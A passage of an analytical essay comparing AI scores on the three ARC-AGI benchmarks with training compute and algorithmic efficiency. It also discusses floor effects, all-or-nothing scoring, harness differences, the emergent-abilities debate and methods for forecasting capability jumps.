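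Those lists set an upper limit on the average score for five of the public games, which had exactly ten players each, so the lists cover every player. If each player had matched the baseline on every level they completed, the environment cap alone would determine their scores, and the average would be 44% on ka59, 46% on ft09, 71% on vc33, 74% on ar25 and 100% on r11l, or 67% across the five. The true average must be lower, because the baseline is a median and some of the people who completed each level took more moves than that.

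momom2 also objected that the score hides performance above the human level. This is correct for a game as a whole. An AI that finishes every level in half the human number of moves scores 100%, the same as an AI that exactly matches the baseline.

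## Scores over time compared with training compute

AI systems went from near zero to high scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI, and did so faster each time. Over the same years, developers trained their models with more and more compute. If the added compute caused the gains, models trained with more of it should have scored higher, and the gains should be roughly in proportion to the increases in compute. Researchers can check this only for models whose training compute is known or estimated, which excludes most of the newest ones.

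### The record on each version

ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that covers June to November 2026, is the most complete recent source. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* covers the first years of ARC-AGI-1, with scores from GPT-3 to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* covers late 2025. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the best launch score for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September result. The table lists landmarks and leaves out many models in between.

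| Test | Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | ARC Prize |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | ARC Prize |
| | December 2024 | o3 (two settings) | 75.7% and 87.5% | ARC Prize |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | over 90% | The Decoder |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | best models at the time of the ARC-AGI-2 paper | about 3% | Chollet and colleagues |
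| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | The Decoder |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | The Decoder |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Buntz |
| | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (Standard harness) | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

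On ARC-AGI-1, more than five years passed between GPT-3's score of zero and the first score above 90%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from about 3% to 92.5% in 14 months. Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, but they stayed close to zero for the first months. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best launch-day score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, slightly below the figure in the table. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for the newer GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for the newer Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, before GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

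ARC-AGI-3 scores are comparable only when the harness is the same. ARC Prize now reports results with a Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features supplied by the model's developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as headlines encouraged readers to do, credits the new model with part of the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran its own test with two such memory features turned on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

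Most scores from the last months of 2026 are near the top of the scale. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Opus 5.5 (September) scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and has no ARC-AGI-3 result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (October) scored 98.5%, 91.3% and 97.46% on the three tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 (November) scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100%. The list does not name the harness used for ARC-AGI-3. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later ARC-AGI-3 scores above 90% probably come from that harness too.

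Ten entries on the list share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all fail the same one or two tasks. Either way, the test no longer separates these models, so a chart of their scores against training compute, or any other variable, would be flat.

High scores were also not universal among models released in late 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and 23.5% the next day. Whatever raised the leaders' scores had evidently not reached every developer.

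### How fast training compute grew

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models. There appear to be no public estimates for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4, which account for most of the gains of 2026. This is the main limit on any attempt to explain those gains by scale, because without compute figures researchers cannot fit a line or curve relating scores to compute and measure how much of the variation in scores it accounts for.

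Release dates are a poor substitute, because newer models differ from older ones in much besides training compute.

The general trend in training compute allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing by four to five times a year. At five times a year, compute would have grown about 6.5-fold in the 14 months in which the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 3% to 92.5%, and roughly doubled in the five months or so between the launches of ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra.

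A company can depart from the trend with one very large training run, so GPT-6 Astra may have used far more than twice the compute of the models tested in March. But explaining the rise by training compute requires assuming either such a jump or a much larger gain per unit of compute than earlier models had shown.

### What scaling did for base models

The compute figures are better for the years before reasoning models. Chollet has used them to argue that scale alone did little for fluid intelligence. In a June 2025 talk at a Y Combinator conference, he said developers had scaled up base models roughly 50,000-fold since 2019, while scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen only from 0% to about 10%.

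The round multiple he gave fits public estimates if the starting point is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Epoch AI puts GPT-2's training compute at about 2 × 10²¹ floating-point operations and GPT-4.5's at more than 10²⁶, a ratio of at least 50,000. But the ARC Prize timeline starts a year later with GPT-3, for which OpenAI reported about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, the increase is at least 300-fold and probably less than a few thousand-fold. The smaller multiple is safer to use because GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 both have ARC-AGI-1 scores.

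It still supports Chollet's main point. Over those years, base models went from weak to strong performance on examinations in law, medicine and school subjects, but gained only ten points on ARC-AGI-1.

At the bottom of the item response curve, a model can gain several units of ability while its score stays close to zero. Scaling could therefore have improved the successors to GPT-3 a good deal before their scores rose noticeably above GPT-3's zero. But base models trained with several hundred times more compute still fell well short of the difficulty of the tasks.

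A rough calculation gives a sense of how far short. On the simplest curve, ability relative to difficulty equals the logarithm of the odds of success:

ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

In log-odds, GPT-4o's 5% is −2.9 and GPT-4.5's 10% is −2.2, a gain of about 0.75. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and each further tenfold increase added the same 0.75, a base model would need nearly four more tenfold increases to reach 66%, or +0.65. That is several thousand times GPT-4.5's compute, and would take more than five years if compute grew fivefold each year. The compute estimate is meaningful only to an order of magnitude, because it extrapolates from two models and treats all the tasks as equally difficult.

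OpenAI released a model that scored 66% less than six months after GPT-4.5.

"Base model" has also become harder to define. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as examples. A recent model with its reasoning switched off also counts as one when it answers, but its developers may already have trained it heavily on reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at its "none" setting with the Standard harness. Chollet's claim concerns models with little such training, so a high score from a 2026 model with reasoning off would not refute it.

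### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which is unusual for a newer model.

In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-4.5 scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-5 scored 65.7% at its high reasoning setting. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-4.5 scored close to zero, while AI Stats, an unofficial collection of benchmark results, lists 9.9% for GPT-5 at high effort. If total training compute determined the scores, GPT-5 should have scored slightly lower than GPT-4.5.

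GPT-4.5 is a base model and was OpenAI's largest when it came out, while GPT-5 is a reasoning model. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had found better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run, and that it lacked the time and computing capacity to do both at full scale. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

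The comparison therefore rules out the explanation that scores follow total training compute regardless of how it is used. Several other explanations remain possible, because GPT-5 used much more computation on each answer, benefited from another half a year of improvements in method, and may have trained on more puzzles like those in the test. The comparison also doesn't show that larger pretraining runs are unhelpful. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might have scored higher than GPT-5, but OpenAI never released one.

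A second comparison comes from a small model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which ARC Prize listed in August 2026, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, exactly the score that o3 had reached at its most expensive setting 20 months earlier. The name indicates 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), whereas GPT-3, which scored zero, had 175 billion. A common rule of thumb for pretraining compute is

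compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or piece of a word. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its earlier Qwen3 models. If it used the same amount for this one, pretraining took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4.5, which scored 10%.

The rule omits reinforcement learning and the compute behind any training data that larger models generated. A small model can learn from worked solutions that a bigger model produced, in which case the bigger model's training contributes to the result but isn't counted in the small model's total. The comparison therefore shows that a model of modest size can hold the skill that ARC-AGI-1 measures, but not how much compute the whole field used to find and transmit that skill.

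### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ARC-AGI scores alone can't show whether AI improved unusually fast in 2024 and 2025, or improved at its usual pace and happened to cross the range of ability that these tests can distinguish. Answering this requires a scale that covers many benchmarks and has no floor or ceiling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt at such a scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which applies the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

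expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which describes how quickly scores on it rise with ability.

The benchmarks do not all need to include the same models. If an old model took tests A and B, and a new model took tests B and C, researchers can use B to compare the difficulty of A with that of C. With enough overlaps, the method places GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale, even though the tests that challenged GPT-4 are too easy for GPT-6 Astra. Ho and colleagues did not assume any relationship between ability and time or compute, so researchers can use the results to test for one.

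The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning scores to two reference models. The best model scored about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model) and 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5). MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* noted that GPT-6 Astra set a new record of about 167 in September 2026.

Epoch AI found that a line with one bend, in April 2024, fits the best scores over time better than a straight line does. After the bend, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

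OpenAI first previewed o1 in September 2024, five months after the bend. A bend fitted to a small number of record-setting models can easily be off by several months, so the dates are close enough to suggest that reasoning models caused the acceleration. But the fit can't identify a cause, and developers changed other things in the same period, including the quality of training data. A sudden increase in training compute is a less likely explanation, because GPT-5 set the record on the index with less total training compute than GPT-4.5.

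The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Many current AI tests cover mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning works best in fields like these, where software can check answers automatically. An index built from those tests will therefore show a larger acceleration than one built from, say, judgements of literary quality.

ARC-AGI scores rose more abruptly than the index. The item response curve predicts this for a single hard test even when ability grows steadily. On the simplest version of the curve, the rise from 3% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 equals about six units of ability. The steep rise in scores is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough in 2025 or 2026. The gain in units of ability is better evidence, and six units in 14 months is still very fast compared with the 0.75 units between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

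### Whether one general factor explains the scores

An index that gives each model a single ability score presupposes something like Spearman's general factor *g*. Several studies have looked for such a factor in language models.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in their scores. This factor had a correlation of 0.49 with model size, so size accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the factor (0.49² = 0.24). In a later study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac (2024) again found a general factor that was positively related to size, with diminishing returns for larger models. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, since models with more and better training text would do well on all the tests.

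*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few dimensions, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. Within a family of models, built by one developer to one recipe, this general measure of ability rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. The relationship differed between families because some developers obtained more ability from the same compute.

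This result explains why scores follow training compute closely when a developer trains one model at several sizes, but much less closely when an outsider compares models from different years and companies, which were trained in different ways.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting text). The three factors related differently to model size. Differences between the samples of models explain some of the disagreement over whether one factor is enough. A leaderboard that ranges from tiny models to large ones will produce a big general factor because the large models do better on every task, just as a study that mixed toddlers with adults would find one factor behind reading, running and arithmetic.

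It is less clear whether ARC-AGI follows the general factor, because these studies predate the rise in ARC-AGI scores. The ARC test in the leaderboard that Ilić used is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, scores on most benchmarks rose sharply while ARC-AGI-1 scores barely moved. ARC-AGI may measure a separate ability, or it may be a very hard test of the same general ability, in which case scores would stay near zero until models improved enough and then rise quickly. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking whether models of about the same general ability also score about the same on ARC-AGI.

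On ARC Prize's list, models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 mostly do well on ARC-AGI-2, but there are large exceptions. Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8-27B both scored 87.5% on the first test, but 67.1% and 42.4% on the second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 tied at 94.5% on the first and differed by more than 12 points on the second. If each test's score depended only on a single ability, models that tied on the first test would also tie on the second, apart from chance. With about 100 tasks per test, chance can produce a gap of several points, but the roughly 25-point gap between Grok and Qwen is hard to explain that way.

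Model rankings can even reverse between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 led Claude Opus 5 by 92.5% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but trailed it by 7.8% to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Part of the reversal is due to the harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would have led on the games too. Another possible cause is training aimed at the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, while ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better reasoning. Either way, a shared factor may account for much of the variation in ARC-AGI scores, but a developer's choices can make a model score much higher or lower than that factor would predict.

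### Price and algorithmic efficiency

If scores recently grew faster than training compute, methods must have improved. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency and measure it as the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly three a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made the same kind of estimate using ability scores instead of text prediction, and found a higher rate that was still broadly consistent with earlier work.

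*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compiled several years of benchmark scores and prices for using models. The price of a fixed level of performance in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper chips and smaller profit margins contribute to falling prices. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can host, so competition keeps margins low. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. About a factor of three a year remained, which they attributed to better algorithms.

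Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or roughly 24-fold over the 14 months of the ARC-AGI-2 rise. From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, effective compute grew by tens of thousands of times on the same assumptions, yet the ARC-AGI-1 score rose by ten points. Average efficiency gains are therefore too slow to explain the later rise in scores, and efficiency on ARC-like tasks must have improved much faster than average.

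Prices on ARC-AGI-1 support the same conclusion. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), compared the preview version of o3, which scored about 75% at $200 per task, with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% at $0.493. The price of that score fell about 400-fold in 11 months, while Gundlach and colleagues found declines of 5- to 10-fold a year elsewhere. The $200 price is an estimate because OpenAI never sold the preview version of o3, and that version was an inefficient first attempt that generated many answers to each task. If the true starting price was $20, the fall would still be about 40-fold.

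For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies refinement loops, in which a program repeatedly improves its solution to each task, as the defining theme of the year. Prices at the top of the range continued to drop. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra and says the new models also need fewer output tokens on demanding work.

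When the price of correct answers falls unusually fast on one kind of puzzle, developers may have found general methods that happen to help most on such puzzles, or they may have trained on so many similar puzzles that their models no longer need long searches. Price data can't distinguish between these explanations, because both make correct answers cheaper.

On ARC-AGI-3, AI remains expensive compared with people. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9% at about $340 per game, still more than 25 times the human figure.

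## What a score near zero does and does not show

Base models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and the best models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 when each came out. One explanation is that the models lacked fluid intelligence altogether. ARC Prize Foundation implies this about the early base models when it credits reasoning during the test with giving language models their first "non-zero fluid intelligence". In a January 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible and took failure on it as a sign of "a near-total inability to adapt".

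The other explanation is a floor effect, in which a test fails to tell weak systems apart because all of them score near zero. A system with some fluid intelligence can then get the same score as a system with none.

Results on earlier versions of ARC-AGI help to interpret a score near zero on a later one. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues listed systems with scores on both grid tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on all three versions. The table uses Opus 4.8's high-effort setting for the grid tests.

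| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (program search, 2020) | 17.0% | 1.6% | |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% | |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% | |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 72.1% | 1.5% |

A score near zero does not by itself show that a model has no fluid intelligence. For example, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but its higher score on ARC-AGI-1 was taken as evidence of the ability. Opus 4.8 likewise scored 1.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games despite higher scores on earlier tests. Those higher scores may have come from training on similar puzzles, and the foundation suspects recent models of such training. But that explanation undermines the claim that ARC-AGI-1 marked the arrival of fluid intelligence in machines. The foundation grants that current models have some fluid intelligence and describes ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of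 the gap that remains.

ARC-AGI-1 has no easier version, so the question stays open for base models. The answer depends partly on how much ability a model can have and still score near zero.

### How much ability no successes can hide

Suppose a model solves none of 120 tasks, the number in the private set of ARC-AGI-2. If its true success rate on tasks of this kind is p, the chance of that result is

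(1 − p)^120

A model with a true success rate of 2.5% has about a 5% chance of solving none of 120 tasks. Statisticians conventionally reject only rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so a model that solves none of 120 tasks may have a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives approximately this limit, which is about 3% for the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

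The item response curve converts these success rates into estimates of ability. A rate of 2.5% puts a model about 3.7 units below the difficulty of the tasks, and a rate of 0.1% puts it about 6.9 units below. A model could therefore improve by more than three units and still solve none of the tasks. The rise from 3% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 corresponds to a gain of about six units, so the undetected improvement may have been half as large as this measured gain.

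Small scores above zero are nearly as vague as a score of zero. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude 3.7's 0.9% is about one task in 120, and o3's 3.0% is between three and four. One success in 120 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 4.6%, and four successes give 0.9% to 8.3%. These ranges overlap widely, so the two scores alone do not show that o3 was better.

Chollet and colleagues similarly do not treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as meaningful, because such scores probably come from crude heuristics or from rules that happen to fit a task. In their experience, a consistent signal appears only above 5%. Every ARC-AGI-2 score in their table was below that threshold. Icecuber scored higher than Claude 3.7 and o1-pro on ARC-AGI-2, although it scored lower than both on ARC-AGI-1.

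The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb, but the statistics roughly support it. Six successes in 120 tasks give a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, which excludes zero. By the same rule, if a score of 3% is too low to show that a model has some fluid intelligence, a score of 0.9% is not evidence that another model has less.

### All-or-nothing marking

A grid task gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability. The chance of solving the task is the per-step probability raised to the tenth power:

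| Success per step | Success on the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model must get all of them right to solve it. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right would solve about one task in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 120 tasks. Improving from 50% to 80% per step would raise its expected score by about 11 percentage points. Improving from 80% to 95% would raise it by about another 49.

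A model can get almost every cell of a grid right and still rarely produce a perfect grid. A 20 × 20 answer has 400 cells. A model that gets each cell right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect grid only 1.8% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it would succeed 67% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, because a model that misreads the rule gets many cells wrong at once, while one that understands it tends to get them all right. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of a perfect answer for a given success rate per step or cell. The calculation shows how partial ability could produce a near-zero score, but finding out whether it did would require scoring each step.

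Partial marks also have problems. In the falling-objects task described earlier, a solver that returned the new input unchanged would get 14 of the 20 cells right, or 70%, without understanding anything. Many ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also meant to test whether a solver can carry a chain of steps through to the end. On that view, a model that gets each step right half the time does not have half the ability, just as a pupil who gets steps wrong that often cannot do long division.

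### What half a per cent means on ARC-AGI-3

The games give partial credit, but a weak player earns very little of it. A level that takes an AI twice the human number of moves earns 25%, a level that takes five times as many earns 4%, and the foundation stops any slower attempt. Very different performances can therefore produce scores near zero. An AI that beat every level of every game in five times the human number of moves would score 4%, while one that matched people on the first level of each game but never completed the second would score up to 4.8% if each game had six levels.

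An AI that finished everything in twice the human number of moves would still score 25%, so the forum writer momom2 overstated the case in complaining that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an AI matches the best people. The complaint is fair at the low end, where an AI that wins every game can score lower than an AI that wins none.

Most models tested in the first months scored 0.5% or less. With 55 games of five levels each, a first level solved at human efficiency adds

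1/15 × 1/55 = 0.12 percentage points

A score of 0.5% could thus come from about four tutorial levels. But the real games have at least six levels, so each tutorial level would add 0.09 points or less, and reaching 0.5% would take about six of them. Completing one game in twice the human number of moves would add nearly as much, 0.45 points. However, Alberto notes that GPT-5.6 Sol became the first verified frontier model to solve a whole game in July 2026, so earlier scores must have come from scattered levels.

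Luck probably played only a small part. Random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. If all 55 hidden games began with a level like that, a player moving at random would win about 0.15 first levels per test run, so even one win would be unusual. But a model can also pass a level by systematic trial and error. On the public game ar25, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level after 136 moves of probing and never stated the rule, according to ARC Prize. Opus 4.8 worked out early that two shapes moved as mirror images, and finished in 24 moves. Both runs would score the same on a plain count of completed levels, which is the best argument for such a steep penalty on extra moves.

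### The launch ranking and the April 2026 rule change

Models that score near zero can be ranked by very small differences. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize Foundation reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. First and third place were 0.12 points apart. In six-level games, the third-place model could have more than closed that gap by solving the first level of two more games at human efficiency. Buntz gives 0.50% for Opus 4.6, which is twice the foundation's figure and would have put it first.

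On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median human baseline and raised the level cap, which made the launch scores harder to compare with later ones. It also released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games that day. ARC Prize estimated that the new rules added about half a point to scores in general, which is more than any of the foundation's four launch scores. The launch scores differed by so little that their ranking gave almost no information about which model was better at unfamiliar games.

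The wording of the prompt also affected the early scores. Only a model's written reply carried over from one turn to the next, so a model could keep notes only by writing them there. ARC Prize noticed that the GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with only a move and so kept no notes. It rewrote the prompt to tell models explicitly that their replies would carry forward, but did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* later made a related complaint, attributing much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to settings in the harness.

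Chollet rejects the idea that low scores merely reflect a bare prompt and a missing harness. He argues, as The Decoder reported, that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent system should not need special help either. This is a good reason to exclude strategies engineers wrote for the games. The argument is less convincing when one added sentence in the prompt determines whether a model keeps notes, since people in the trials did not have to be told that they would remember their last move.

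### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden rises from zero on other tests. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ability is emergent if models perform at chance until they reach a certain scale and then do much better than chance. Its examples include multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks. Many readers concluded that developers could not predict what a larger model would be able to do.

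Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might create the apparent jumps. As a model grows, the probability it gives to each correct token rises smoothly. An answer counts as an exact match only if every token is right, so the chance of a match is the product of those probabilities. As in the ten-step calculation, a smooth rise per token then produces a long flat stretch in the score followed by a steep climb. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises the result that most of the apparent emergence disappears under continuous measures, such as the log-likelihood of the right answer or the edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one.

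One answer to Schaeffer is that some thresholds remain under any metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pretraining loss (the average error in predicting text) instead of their size. They found that some abilities appear only when the loss falls below a certain value, even when measured with continuous metrics. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They also pointed out that a smooth curve can still contain a jump that matters in practice, where a model rises from below the baseline to above it.

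Newer experiments have found abrupt changes without relying on exact-match scores. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed models through training and found that on some tests they switched back and forth between modes of behaviour. To check whether this was an artefact of the metric, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the switching remained. Results on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same training, so general noise in the tests was not the cause.

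The random values a model starts from can also matter. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely, depending on their starting values. Larger models succeed more often. The paper examined Pythia, a family of small open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten sets of starting values for each size. It found that the ability to do a task appeared suddenly when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to.

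If three in ten models of a certain size can do a task perfectly and the rest cannot do it at all, their average score is 30%, although no model scores 30%. As size increases, the average can rise smoothly even though each model's score jumps. These results show that a sudden change can look smooth, the reverse of Schaeffer's finding. A company that trains its largest model only once could not tell whether a failure came from unlucky starting values or from a lack of scale. But the experiments used models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and nobody has shown that ARC-AGI scores depend on the starting values in this way.

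This dispute has limited bearing on ARC-AGI for two reasons. First, Wei's term concerned models that grew in scale, whereas ARC-AGI-1 scores rose sharply when developers introduced reasoning models. Second, ARC Prize called o3's 75.7% a "step-function increase", but part of that jump came from testing a costly setting first. In the May 2025 table from Chollet and colleagues, reasoning models fill much of the gap, with scores of 23.3% for o1-pro, 34.5% for o3-mini, 41.8% for o4-mini and 53.0% for the released o3.

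Claiming emergence also means assuming that the ability is new and general. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists the assumptions behind such claims, including that the model did not rely on memorised training data or other shortcuts, and that simpler models lack the ability. Outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model relied on memorised data if its training data is undisclosed.

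### Forecasting a jump from smoother measures

If ability grows while the score stays near zero, a finer measurement should detect the growth. The most direct way to get one is to sample more answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes PassUntil, a 2024 method with effectively unlimited resolution. The tester keeps drawing answers to a task until one is correct. If that takes about 1,000 draws, the estimated success rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a single pass through 120 tasks would usually produce a score of zero. Researchers can measure such rates in small models and use them to predict the success rates of larger ones.

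The method would suit ARC-AGI, where software can check an answer exactly, but it would be expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task in December 2025. At that price, drawing 1,000 answers to each of 120 tasks would cost $264,000.

Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task being tested, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. They used the size of this shift to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without the extra training. DataDecide (2025) tested whether small models can show which of several training datasets will work best for a large one. Measures of likelihood made the outcome more than 80% predictable on several common benchmarks, with 0.01% of the large model's compute. These benchmarks covered school knowledge, common sense and short programs, so the result may not carry over to tests built around unfamiliar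 tasks.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked inside models for early signs of the ability to continue a repeated sequence. It used copies of Pythia models saved at stages during training. To continue a repeated sequence, a model needs a component called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and looks up what came next. The induction head depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token.

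After about a billion tokens of training, the simpler component already scored 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the induction head scored 0.019 and the model could barely copy. By the next saved stage, the induction score had reached 0.93 and the model copied well. In four of five sets of models, the simpler component gave an earlier warning than the training loss did, even though the researchers had used hindsight to choose the best possible threshold for the loss. They reported that both the component and the loss gave better warning than they had predicted when they preregistered the study.

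This is the clearest evidence that a model can make real progress while its score stays near zero. When the models could barely copy, they already had one of the two parts they needed. But the researchers knew where to look because earlier work had explained how copying works. There is no comparable account of how a model solves an ARC-AGI task, and companies do not let outsiders inspect the internals of their leading models.

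### What a first score clearly above the floor establishes

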